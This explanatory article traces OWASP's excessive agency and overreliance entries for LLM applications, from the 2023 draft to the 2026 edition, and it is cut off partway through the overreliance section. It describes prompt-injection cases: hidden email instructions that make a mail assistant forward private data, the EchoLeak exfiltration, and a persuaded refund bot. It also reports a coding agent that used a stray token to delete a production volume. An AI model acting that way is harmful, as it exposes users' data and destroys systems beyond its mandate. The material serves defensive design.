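# Excessive agency and overreliance: the entries in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications that need no attacker

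## What is the OWASP list, and what does "needs no attacker" mean?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text for chatbots, coding assistants and similar products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open community, published the third edition on August 3, 2026. Many entries concern attacks on a system, but two describe design weaknesses that can cause harm when nobody is attacking. One is excessive agency, in which a system can do more than its task requires. The other is overreliance, in which people or programs act on a model's output without checking it adequately. OWASP has called the overreliance entry Misinformation since the 2025 edition.

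OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that has worked since 2001 to improve software security. Its best-known publication is a Top 10 for web applications, now in its 2025 edition. OWASP describes that list as an awareness document, meaning that it draws developers' attention to common risks. Specific controls that developers can verify are in other publications, such as the much longer Application Security Verification Standard. OWASP's GenAI project follows the same pattern with its LLM list and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems that act more independently.

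None of these lists has legal force, because OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for LLM applications, reports that auditors and corporate buyers still treat OWASP's material as a baseline and cite it in audit findings and procurement questionnaires. Respan labels its own test results with OWASP identifiers, so it has a commercial interest in the list's standing. The project counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the first 48 hours, which shows wide interest but not whether auditors use the list. If Respan is right about buyers, OWASP's wording of an entry can affect what a supplier has to demonstrate before a sale.

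SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article that the magazine produced in partnership with the project, gives the 2026 entries in this order:

1. Prompt injection: input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised.
3. Excessive agency: the system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.
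4. Supply chain: models, data or components from outside turn out to be flawed or tampered with.
5. Data and model poisoning: manipulated data gives the model biases or hidden faults.
6. Unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use of the model exhausts money or computing capacity.
7. Misinformation: wrong or unsupported output looks credible enough to act on.
8. Hidden context exposure: instructions not meant for users leak out.
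9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws affect the similarity search that selects material for the model to read.
10. Improper output handling: other software uses the model's output without validating it.

The order reflects a vote by practitioners and, for the first time in 2026, a record of real incidents.

### A model that reads email

An LLM application is any software that includes a large language model. In the simplest kind, the model returns text and a person reads it. Many also give the model extensions, which are functions it can call to act on another system. Vendors also call them tools, plugins or skills.

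The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the text of that entry in the previous edition, gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. When the user asks what arrived this morning, the application passes the request to the model, along with a description of the available functions. The model outputs a call to the mail-reading function rather than an answer. Ordinary program code carries out the call and fetches the messages, and the application then feeds their text back to the model, which produces the summary. The model only generates text throughout, and the extension connects that text to a real mailbox.

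An application is an agent when the model chooses the actions itself, often over many steps, with the result of each call feeding into the next.

In OWASP's example, the developer has picked a ready-made extension to summarise mail, but it can also send messages, which summarising never requires. The send function normally goes unused, and the developer may not remember that it exists. But if the model ever outputs a command to send a message, the extension will send it.

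### Which security terms imply an attacker?

Most security vocabulary is about more than attackers. The definitions here come from two American organizations: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues technical standards and guidance, and MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaws in software and hardware. NIST's *Glossary* gathers definitions from many separate publications, including more than a dozen for "vulnerability", and NIST warns readers against treating them as "official" or "preferred".

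A weakness is the underlying flaw. NIST's entry for *weakness* begins with a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". MITRE's *About CWE* defines it as a condition in a component that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Neither wording mentions an attacker, and both cover the mail assistant's unneeded ability to send mail.

Sources define "vulnerability" differently. The most common wording in NIST's *vulnerability* entry is a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". The words "or triggered" bring in accidents, because NIST's *threat source* entry covers both deliberate exploitation and "a situation and method that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". One of the NIST publications behind that entry gives technical failure and human error as examples. So on NIST's usual wording, a vulnerability needs no attacker.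 MITRE's *CWE Glossary* has a narrower definition, a flaw resulting from a weakness "that can be exploited" to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A few of NIST's own definitions also mention only exploitation. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of reported vulnerabilities, has a broader definition, conditions or behaviours that allow somebody or something to violate a security policy, and it counts design decisions among the possible causes.

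For most systems the disagreement changes nothing, since an attacker can usually exploit a flaw that an accident can trigger. It matters for a system that outsiders cannot reach, such as an agent that reads only its owner's notes and has an unnecessary ability to delete them. If no outsider can give the model text, it is doubtful that anyone could exploit the flaw in MITRE's sense. The model could still delete the notes by mistake, which is enough to meet NIST's broader wording.

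NIST's *threat* entry defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation or individuals through an information system, for example by destroying or disclosing information. A model that sometimes issues the wrong command fits this definition. Only "attack" clearly needs a hostile party, since the leading definition in NIST's *attack* entry is "any kind of malicious activity" against information or the systems that hold it.

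A trigger is the event that makes the model's output wrong, whether that is the model's own error, an unclear request or an attack. (MITRE's "trigger point" is an unrelated term for a location in program code.) The OWASP GenAI Security Project names two groups of common triggers for excessive agency. One includes hallucination, which it attributes to harmless but badly written prompts or to a model that performs poorly. The other includes prompt injection.

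Hallucination is fabricated output that the application presents as fact, such as a quotation from an email that nobody sent. A model generates text that is likely given what came before it, and likely text can be false even when no one intends it to be.

Prompt injection works through the model's input. Respan explains that the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents all reach the model in a single stream, with no enforced boundary between them. A database can separate commands from data more reliably than an LLM can. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in an email or web page, or hide it in an image, and the model may follow it as though it came from the user.

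### Taking the attacker out of the story

An entry is non-adversarial, meaning it needs no attacker, if a case it covers can still meet its definition once every hostile party is removed. The hostile parties are the outsider who writes a malicious email, the employee with a grudge, and any extension or second agent that either of them has compromised. The developer, the user and the model remain, with all their ordinary mistakes.

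The test depends on what counts as an attacker. MITRE defines an attacker as an actor who tries to reach behaviours or resources outside the product's intended limits for that actor. This definition does not mention motive and allows a service to be an actor, so an agent that tried to open a file outside its assigned folder might count as an attacker. The test uses the everyday sense of a person who intends the harm or the intrusion, so a model that merely goes wrong does not count.

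Applied to four entries, it gives these results:

- Model theft needs an attacker. Somebody has to set out to copy the model without permission. (This was a separate entry in the first edition and now belongs to unbounded consumption.)
- Prompt injection needs one in its usual sense, although OWASP's wording is looser than the usage.
- Excessive agency does not. OWASP defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".
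- Overreliance does not. Kroll, a consultancy that tests AI systems, gives the example of a team that asks a model for code and deploys it without human verification. A programming error by the model is enough to cause harm.

Prompt injection is hard to classify. The 2025 edition describes it as occurring when user prompts alter the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Read literally, that covers cases with no attacker, such as when a user innocently pastes in a memo containing the line "forward this to all staff" and the model treats the line as an order. But when OWASP lists prompt injection among the triggers of excessive agency, the only sources it names are malicious or compromised users, extensions and other agents. Most people in the field also use the term this way, so it makes sense to class prompt injection with the attacks, even though the literal definition is wider.

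Excessive agency and overreliance are not the only entries that can cause harm without an attacker. A customer-service chatbot could disclose sensitive information by including another customer's address in an answer to an ordinary question. Unbounded consumption can also be accidental. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. According to Respan, however, OWASP defines that entry by an attacker who sets off expensive computation at almost no cost. Excessive agency is unusual because its definition applies regardless of the cause. Overreliance also clearly needs no attacker, because the harm comes from acting on wrong output, which models produce even when nobody hostile is involved.

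OWASP's mail assistant example shows how the test works. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the model's output directs the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. Without the attacker, the assistant can still send mail. If the user writes "deal with the builder's invoice", hoping for a summary, the model might output a call that sends the builder a promise to pay. That output would be unexpected, so it fits OWASP's definition, which refers to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs". Only "manipulated" suggests an attacker.

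### An attacker is optional

"Non-adversarial" means that these failures can happen without an attacker, but attackers can still exploit them. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android developers, warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to turn a model's overly broad abilities to malicious ends. The injection triggers the attack, and the excessive agency determines how much damage follows. Attackers can exploit overreliance in a similar way. SC Media notes that data and model poisoning can manipulate recommendations and business decisions. A manipulated recommendation is far more useful to an attacker if the person who receives it does not check it.

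Some defences work whatever the trigger was. The most important is least privilege, which NIST's *least privilege* entry describes as restricting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum their tasks require. The principle is much older than language models and limits the damage from honest errors as well as from intruders. For the mail assistant, it means using an extension that can read messages but not send them, connected to the mail service through a read-only account. The assistant then cannot forward messages in response to the attacker's email, or send the builder a promise after misreading the request about the invoice.

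When the project announced the 2026 edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, urged developers to build controls on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". Fooling a model usually takes an attacker, but a model can also fail without one. An incident classed as excessive agency could have either cause, so an investigator has to establish what triggered it before saying whether there was an attack.

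## How did excessive agency and overreliance get onto the list?

The list began in the spring of 2023, when Steve Wilson, then chief product officer of Contrast Security, was collecting research on LLM security. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on the subject, he recalls using ChatGPT to summarise the papers. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's web application list and asked for a top ten for LLMs in a similar format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer and the author of OWASP's first web list, without telling him that ChatGPT had generated most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

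### The first draft, May 2023

Trend Micro, another security company, dates the first public draft to May 2023. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* lists the draft's ten entries in order. Overreliance on LLM-generated content was sixth, inadequate AI alignment seventh and insufficient access controls eighth. Excessive agency was not on the list. Prompt injection was first, and many of the others were long-standing software problems such as data leakage, unauthorised code execution and improper error handling.

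OWASP's later documents support parts of this account. Version 0.5 still refers to inadequate sandboxing as the third entry and training data poisoning as the tenth, which matches the order ReversingLabs gives. The PDF of version 1.1 has leftover links to pages on insufficient access control and improper error handling, although neither was an entry by then.

In its public code repository, OWASP credits Wilson with contributing the first version. If that version stayed close to what ChatGPT had produced, the idea for an overreliance entry may have first come from ChatGPT.

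ReversingLabs noted that no other OWASP list had anything like overreliance. Chris Hughes, the security chief of the consultancy Aquia, told the publication that overreliance was one of the most pertinent risks in the draft, even though it "isn't necessarily a direct technical vulnerability". He worried that developers who hand their work to a model will lose their own skills. Scott Gerlach of the security company StackHawk pointed to research in which LLM-generated code often introduced more vulnerabilities. Both men described harms that can occur without an attacker, but they were commenting on the draft, so their views are not evidence of why the entry was included.

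### From 43 proposals to ten entries

Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people to take an interest. By the time he spoke to ReversingLabs, 260 had signed up to the expert group, which had given itself eight weeks to finish a first version. He thought one of the biggest challenges would be getting so many specialists from different disciplines to agree on ten entries.

According to version 1.1 of the list (OWASP, 2023), the group's members brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats, then reduced them to ten in several rounds of voting. A sub-team examined each of the ten, and the public could comment, raise issues, or submit changes to the text. Some of the write-ups were separate files in the project's repository. One, by John Sotiropoulos, was titled "Insecure Plugin Integration", and a similar entry made the list.

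OWASP (2023) released version 0.5 on July 1, when the group had more than 370 members and over 100 active contributors. Only four subjects from the May draft still had their own entries: prompt injection, data leakage, training data poisoning and overreliance, which fell from sixth to ninth. Six entries were new, including excessive agency in eighth place.

OWASP probably reorganised the whole list rather than exchanging one entry for another, and it did not record any one-for-one replacements. The closest successor to insufficient access controls, which had been eighth in May, was permission issues rather than excessive agency. Permission issues was another new entry, about plugins that act without proper authorisation. Excessive agency overlaps with the old entry on inadequate sandboxing, because both concern what a model can reach.

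From version 0.5 onwards, the definition of excessive agency applied regardless of the trigger. OWASP justified the entry with a comparison to web security. Web developers do not rely on checks that run in the user's browser, because the user can bypass them. OWASP argued that developers likewise should not rely on a model to restrict itself, and should put the limits in the systems the model acts on.

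In one of the draft's two scenarios, a company lets a customer-service model issue refunds and instructs it never to refund more than one month's fee. A malicious customer then persuades the model to refund 100 years of fees. If the refund system itself enforced the one-month limit, the request would fail. That limit would also stop a model that had misread the amount. Both of the draft's scenarios for excessive agency involved an attacker, although OWASP's definition did not require one.

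For overreliance, by contrast, OWASP gave three cases under the heading "Example attack scenarios", and none contained an attack. In one, a company publishes a model's false statements about a product. In another, a news organisation prints an article in which the model has mixed up its sources. In the third, a chatbot user acts on harmful content because nobody has explained the system's limitations.

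### What happened to the alignment entry?

The May draft included an entry called "Inadequate AI alignment" that is not in version 0.5. OWASP's introduction to version 0.5 does not mention the entry.

ReversingLabs summarised the entry as covering models whose objectives and behaviour do not match their intended use. TOPBOTS's *LLM Safety Security*, which drew on the OWASP list, describes it more fully and may reflect the lost text. It attributes misalignment to poorly defined objectives, unsuitable training data or reward functions, or too little training and validation. Its example is a model trained to maximise user engagement, which might favour polarising answers even though the company deploying it never wanted them.

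Excessive agency still covers part of this. If a model with the wrong objectives deletes a file it had no need to touch, the entry applies, because the cause of the model's behaviour does not matter. But the remedies are different, because OWASP's measures against excessive agency restrict what the model can do without changing its objectives. The measures against overreliance in version 0.5 did include tuning the model, but only to make hallucination less likely.

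The engagement-seeking chatbot fits neither entry well. It doesn't act on other systems, and its answers could be polarising without being false. In 2023, overreliance also covered inappropriate content, so it might apply if somebody trusted the answers without checking them. No entry after the May draft deals with the underlying problem that the developer trained the model towards the wrong goal.

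### How attackers entered the examples

OWASP (2023) called version 0.9 its release candidate. The group had grown to more than 440 members, and sub-teams of at least 12 experts had examined each entry. OWASP said it had merged two entries and added one that had narrowly missed version 0.5. A comparison of the two lists shows that permission issues and insecure plugins were merged into insecure plugin design, and that model theft was added. Excessive agency stayed eighth, and in its summary OWASP now named the three causes it still uses: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

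OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on August 1, 2023. The order did not change again that year. Security Affairs' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, which reproduced the list, has excessive agency eighth and overreliance ninth. Version 1.1 followed on October 16. Wilson was still the project lead, and Ads Dawson led both the release and the work on the entries.

By version 1.1, attackers had a larger part in the overreliance scenarios. In the news organisation scenario, a malicious actor now fed the model misleading information to spread disinformation. In a new scenario, a model recommended a code package that did not exist, and a developer who trusted it installed a malicious one, which could only happen if somebody had published harmful code under the invented name. The other two scenarios, about accidental plagiarism and insecure coding suggestions, needed no attacker.

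The wording of excessive agency changed in the same way, but later. Version 1.1 referred to damaging actions in response to "unexpected/ambiguous outputs". OWASP added "manipulated" in the 2025 edition, but this did not narrow the definition.

### Did OWASP explain its choice?

OWASP's introductions to versions 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 explain how the group worked, but not why it included weaknesses that need no attacker. They give no vote totals, and the lists of contributors do not show who proposed which entry. Readers therefore cannot tell from them whether the members debated including such weaknesses.

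The group's stated purpose partly explains why both entries made the list. In version 0.5, OWASP wrote that it aimed to identify the top "security and safety issues" for developers and security teams. Safety usually includes accidents, so both entries fell within that scope.

The intended readers may also help explain why both entries were included. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reported that the project wrote the document for software developers, because they connect critical systems and data to these models. A developer whose application deletes the wrong records has to fix the design whether the cause was an intruder or a badly worded request. This reason is plausible, but nobody in the project is on record as giving it. The group dropped alignment, which also needed no attacker, so it was not trying to cover every such failure.

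### The 2025 edition and the end of the plugin entry

Preparations for the next edition started with a survey of practitioners. According to Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, the resulting areas of focus were data privacy, safety and bias, and vulnerability mapping. Wilson described the planned version as the list's first major revision. OWASP (2024) published the 2025 edition on November 18, 2024. According to Respan, the community vote alone still determined the ranking.

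Excessive agency rose from eighth to sixth. Overreliance stayed ninth under its new name, Misinformation, which shifted attention from the user's behaviour to the model's output.

OWASP removed insecure plugin design from the list. Respan reports that OWASP moved the part about what a tool is allowed to do into excessive agency, and the part about where the tool came from into supply chain. Respan does not say why OWASP made the change.

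Excessive agency needed little rewriting to take in its share of the entry on insecure plugins, because the two entries already overlapped. Its examples in version 1.1 included a plugin that only needs to read a database but can also change and delete records. The OWASP GenAI Security Project kept all six examples in the 2025 edition, mostly replacing the word "plugin" with "extension". The main addition to the preventive measures was advice to sanitise what goes into and comes out of the model. This is close to the original complaint in version 0.5 that insecure plugins accepted free-form text, such as a complete database query, where a few checked values would have been safer.

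In the same revision, OWASP relaxed its advice on human approval. In version 1.1, it had recommended that a person approve all actions before the system takes them, but in the 2025 version it recommends approval only for high-impact actions.

Some of the May draft's concern with access control probably did reach excessive agency, but indirectly. It passed into permission issues in version 0.5 and then into insecure plugin design, which OWASP summarised in version 0.9 as involving "insufficient access control". When OWASP split up the plugin entry 18 months after the first draft, it moved the question of what a tool is allowed to do to excessive agency.

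### Positions from 2023 to 2026

Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2023 that he expected updates every six to 12 months and more use of data from real breaches. The 2025 edition came 13 months after version 1.1, and the 2026 edition came more than 20 months after that. The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data in the ranking. Before then, the vote alone set the order, and overreliance was ninth in every version from 0.5 to the 2025 edition.

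| Version | Date | Excessive agency | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | May 2023 | Not on the list | 6th, as Overreliance on LLM-generated content |
| 0.5 | July 1, 2023 | 8th | 9th |
| 0.9 | July 2023 | 8th | 9th |
| 1.0 | August 1, 2023 | 8th | 9th |
| 1.1 | October 16, 2023 | 8th | 9th |
| 2025 edition | November 18, 2024 | 6th | 9th, as Misinformation |
| 2026 edition | August 3, 2026 | 3rd | 7th, as Misinformation |

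## What is excessive agency?

The OWASP GenAI Security Project defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model malfunction. Agency here means the ability to act on other systems through extensions. *Excessive Agency in LLMs*, by the monitoring company Coralogix, explains that generating text does not count on its own. A chatbot with no extensions therefore cannot have excessive agency, however bad its answers are.

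Excessive agency is a fault in the system's design, whatever causes the model to malfunction. Before the model receives its first request, the developer has chosen the extension and the account it uses, and decided whether anyone must confirm the action. A reviewer can therefore find excessive agency by reading the configuration, without finding a prompt that makes the model fail.

One of the two leads of the 2026 edition makes the same point in a post for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. The post calls a model with too many permissions a "standing incident" that lacks only a trigger, but the trigger it gives, "one bad instruction", sounds like an attack. Coralogix states more explicitly that the causes are structural and that a poorly performing model is enough to set off the damage.

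The definition still requires something to be wrong with the output. If a user clearly asks an agent to delete a folder and then regrets the deletion, the output was neither unexpected nor ambiguous. The missing confirmation step may be a design flaw, but the model did not malfunction.

OWASP also distinguishes excessive agency from improper output handling, in which software uses the model's output without enough scrutiny. A command to delete a file can pass every format check and still be damaging if the application never needed to delete files.

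### The three root causes

OWASP attributes excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy, and often to a combination. Functionality is the set of operations an extension makes available to the model. Permissions are what the extension's account is allowed to do in the outside system. Autonomy is how far a call can proceed before a person or another system independently confirms it.

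In OWASP's main example of excessive functionality, an agent needs to read documents from a repository, but the developer picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, the developer replaces a trial extension with a better one but forgets to remove the original, so the model can still call it. In the third, an extension meant to run one specific shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) fails to block others. OWASP recommends narrow functions, so an application that has to write a file should have an extension that only writes files, rather than a general shell extension that could run any command.

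Unneeded functions, such as the mail assistant's ability to send, are easy to miss. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that ordinary use does not reveal unwanted routes into a system, because ordinary users don't try them.

An extension can have excessive permissions even when it offers only the right functions. OWASP describes an extension that is meant to read from a database but connects through an account that can also change the data, with UPDATE, INSERT and DELETE permissions as well as SELECT. In its other example, an extension fetches the current user's documents through a privileged account that can open every user's files. Making that account read-only would not solve the problem, because the extension could still read other users' documents.

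The line between functionality and permissions is not always clear. Coralogix discusses the over-privileged database account under both headings, but OWASP's *LLM08*, the entry in version 1.1, labels it a permissions problem. OWASP's label makes sense because an administrator can fix the problem in the database, by withdrawing the account's right to delete, without changing the extension's code.

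Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without independent confirmation. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user. The function and the permission may both be necessary, since people do want to delete documents. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the extension or the downstream system it acts on. An application that writes social media posts would ask for approval inside the function that publishes them, so the model cannot skip that step. OWASP doesn't define "high-impact", so each developer has to decide which actions qualify.

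### The mail assistant, with and without an attacker

OWASP's mail assistant has all three faults. Its extension can send messages although the job is to summarise them, its account has permission to send, and nobody reviews a message before it leaves. With a malicious email, the failure could unfold as follows:

1. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model outputs a read call, and the extension fetches the messages, including the attacker's.
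3. The application feeds the messages to the model, which follows the hidden instructions and outputs a call to search the inbox for sensitive information.
4. The model outputs a send call containing what the search found, addressed to the attacker.
5. The extension passes the call to the mail service, which delivers the message.

The invoice example from earlier needs no attacker:

1. A builder sends the user an ordinary invoice.
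2. The user writes "deal with the builder's invoice", hoping for a summary. The model outputs a read call, and the extension fetches the invoice.
3. The application feeds the invoice to the model, which treats the request as an instruction to reply.
4. The model outputs a send call containing a promise to pay by Friday, addressed to the builder.
5. The extension passes the call to the mail service, which delivers the message.

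Even a clear request for a summary could end this way if a weak model picked the wrong function. A filter for malicious instructions would not flag the builder's invoice, because it contains none. The mail service could not distinguish the two messages, since both come from the same account in the same format.

OWASP proposes a fix for each root cause. The table shows what could still go wrong if the developer applied only one of them.

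| Root cause removed | Malicious email | Unclear request |
|---|---|---|
| None | Private mail reaches the attacker | The builder receives a promise to pay |
| Excessive functionality: the extension can only read | The attacker's text can still distort the summary | The summary can still be wrong |
| Excessive permissions: the account can only read | The mail service rejects the message, but the summary can still be distorted | The mail service rejects the message, but the summary can still be wrong |
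| Excessive autonomy: the user approves every message | Private mail still leaks if the user approves the draft without noticing | The promise still goes out if the user approves the draft without noticing |

Removing the send function and making the account read-only are both useful because each covers a gap in the other. A compromised extension, which OWASP lists as a trigger, could use the account directly, whatever functions it officially offers, and only the account's permissions would then limit the damage. If a mail service offers only full access, the developer has to rely on restricting the extension's functions.

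The read-only rows also depend on the assumption that data can leave only through sent mail. Coralogix describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which an email contained instructions in white text on a white background. Copilot placed private data in a web address, and the software automatically fetched that address as though it were an image, so the data got out without anyone sending a message. To prevent leaks, a developer has to consider every channel through which the application can contact the outside world.

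OWASP also suggests limiting how many messages the assistant can send in a given time, which reduces the damage but does not prevent it. The limit made more sense in version 1.1, where the attacker used the mailbox to send spam. In the 2025 edition the attacker steals information, which may take only one message. The limit would not stop the promise to the builder either, since that also takes only one message.

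OWASP's worked scenario uses only the malicious email in both editions. A diagram in the 2026 edition also emphasises attacks. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) says the diagram arranges the ten entries in rings, with the ways into a system on the outside and the resulting harms at the centre. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, among the weaknesses that amplify an attack. A developer who learned about the entry from the scenario or the diagram might conclude that blocking prompt injection was enough, but that would do nothing about the unclear request.

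### Why should the model not check its own actions?

OWASP advises developers to have the downstream system handle authorisation, which means deciding whether an action may go ahead. It cites complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify where each request came from. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned designers against saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since then.

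A model cannot reliably enforce limits on its own actions. In an example from Coralogix, a customer-service model's instructions contain a refund limit, but the refund system does not enforce it. Coralogix calls such a limit a suggestion that the model can ignore under prompt injection. The model processes the limit along with the customer's message, so whatever causes it to output the wrong refund, including an ordinary mistake, can also cause it to misapply the limit.

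The downstream system must also be able to identify the user behind each request. When an extension uses one privileged account for everybody, the document store receives every request from that account and has no basis for refusing any. OWASP therefore recommends that extensions act under the identity of the individual user, with as few permissions as possible. One way to do this is OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account. If the model then requests a colleague's file by mistake, the document store can refuse the request.

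The word "every" in the principle matters because a check on one route does not protect the others. Coralogix mentions an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted a production storage volume. Restricting the agent's own account would not have helped if the token carried wider permissions.

In the 2026 edition, OWASP gives more detail on how to enforce the limits. Respan reports that OWASP now places credentials, and the ability to change anything, in trusted program code, with the least privilege needed for each operation. Calls that need special privileges should go through a deterministic policy engine, which always makes the same decision for the same request. A language model is not guaranteed to do this. The engine rechecks the intent and the call's arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, just before the action happens.

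Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a working system in which Oracle's engineers put Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, in front of an agent's actions. The engine allows or denies each action according to written rules, so the agent never approves its own actions.

A call can change between approval and execution, so the timing of checks matters. A user might approve a message to a colleague, and the model might then change the recipient while revising the draft. An engine would catch this by comparing the final recipient with the approved one, but would miss it if it checked only at approval. The idea has a precedent in the 2025 edition, which included advice for developers to validate every request against security policies.

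*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a column in which Steve Wilson recommends much the same controls. He prefers read-only tools to general connectors and wants requests to run under the user's limited identity. He recommends a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to bear both roles in mind.

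None of this can establish that a permitted action is the right one. If the mail assistant's job includes answering builders, the mail service has to accept its replies, including the mistaken promise. A rule could block replies that mention payment or go to new addresses, but it is harder to see how a fixed rule could check intent, as the 2026 text recommends, when the user has only written "deal with the invoice". The simplest way to find out what the user meant is to ask. A requirement to ask first is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access and that brings in human judgement about whether the access is needed.

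### How much agency is too much?

OWASP measures excess against the "intended operation" of the system. This works well for the mail summariser, because a developer can list the functions that summarising requires and remove the rest. The same function can be excessive in one product and necessary in another. Coralogix points out that an agent that issues refunds without approval might be doing what its developer intended. The ability to issue refunds would be excessive in an assistant that only recommends products.

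The standard is much less clear for a general-purpose agent, such as an assistant that a company gives its staff to help with any work on their computers. Almost every function is necessary for some task that an employee might request, so a reviewer who judges the agent by the product's purpose will find almost nothing excessive. A reviewer who judges it by any single task will find nearly every function excessive, because an agent drafting a letter, for example, doesn't need to be able to delete files.

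The 2026 edition recommends least privilege for each operation, which favours the narrower measure. The assistant would get access to one folder for one job and lose it afterwards. But somebody has to decide what each job requires. If the model decides, it may misunderstand the job and request the wrong access. If the user decides, the assistant has to interrupt constantly, and the user may start approving requests without reading them.

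Developers could also write down the baseline. Coralogix cites guidance for agentic applications that recommends a profile for each tool, covering what it may access, how often it may run and which outside addresses it may contact. Monitoring software can then raise an alert when a call falls outside the profile. The baseline may still be too broad, though, and a developer who declares that the agent needs everything will never see an alert.

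Wilson's rule about actions that are hard to reverse avoids part of the difficulty, because it depends on what the action does rather than on the product's purpose. An assistant could open and rearrange files freely but would have to ask before permanently deleting them. This is probably the most workable option for a general-purpose agent. It does little, though, about confidential files that the agent reads without needing to, because reading leaves a file unchanged even though a disclosure can't be undone.

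OWASP's division between its LLM and agentic lists does not settle the matter either. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as saying that risk moves to the agentic list once a model becomes an actor with tools, memory and downstream consequences. Applied strictly, this rule would remove much of excessive agency from the LLM list, since the entry covers models that can use tools. OWASP kept the entry and, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), added references to the agentic list for cases where the model acts in its own right. Respan adds that many real incidents fall on the boundary and that OWASP advises reading both lists.

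### Can cutting agency make a system less secure?

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical about excessive agency's high position in the OWASP list. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he said, "pointed at the right thing". His reason is that a system can only repair itself if the AI has enough agency to make the repairs. He wants people to set the general direction while the machine finds and closes its own security gaps. He thinks an organisation that cuts back the AI's agency for safety would end up with a less capable and less secure system.

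OWASP's definition addresses part of Maccherone's objection, because the ability to change code is not excessive in a system intended to repair code. His objection is stronger as a warning about practice. A cautious company might remove every ability that looks dangerous, including those an agent needs to fix a known flaw, which would leave the flaw open for longer. Maccherone argued this without measuring how often it happens.

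Maccherone also doubts that checks can work. Reviewers can inspect conventional software before its release because its code is fixed, but an agent generates its behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to contain the damage, but expects companies to respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He would prefer systems that detect a failure quickly, find its exact cause and adapt to prevent it from recurring.

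The best reply is that limits on access do not require anyone to predict behaviour. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and authorisation software, made this case in the same article, although not in direct response to Maccherone. He said that what a fooled model can do depends on its permissions, which can be deterministic even though the model is not. An agent's credentials should give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. An agent that can reach only one customer record cannot expose the whole database, whatever it does.

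Saltzer and Schroeder gave a related reason for denying access by default and listing only what the system permits. If a designer forgets to permit something necessary, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains, but nobody may notice if the designer forgets to prohibit something dangerous. This supports Hayes, but it also partly supports Maccherone, since a repair agent will sometimes lack a permission it turns out to need.

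Fast feedback is most useful when the damage is reversible. A faulty configuration change may be easy to roll back, and an agent that learns from it could become more reliable. But the assistant cannot recall a message that the builder has already read, however quickly it detects the mistake. The OWASP GenAI Security Project makes a similar distinction in the 2025 entry, which lists logging and monitoring as ways to limit the damage from excessive agency rather than prevent it.

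The two approaches can work together in a system that repairs itself. The agent can have broad freedom to change a copy of the software, where a bad repair does little harm, but a change reaches the live system only if it passes a separate test or a person approves it. Pete Pickerill of the database company Liquibase told ReversingLabs that for any agent working on production systems, this verification has to happen outside the model. Maccherone might regard it as one more gate, but the agent would still be free to find the flaw and write the repair.

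## What is overreliance, and why was it renamed misinformation?

Overreliance means checking a model's output less than the model's error rate and the stakes require. A person who approves an agent's actions without checking them, for example, cannot catch its mistakes. Before OWASP renamed the entry "Misinformation", it had begun to shift the definition's emphasis from the people and programs that trust the output to the output itself.

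### Four definitions in three years

In version 1.0, according to a copy of the entry titled *LLM09*, overreliance occurred when "systems or people" depended on a model for decisions or content without sufficient oversight. The fault lay with whoever depended on the model, but one of the examples was a provider that fails to tell its users about the risks, so OWASP did not hold users alone responsible.

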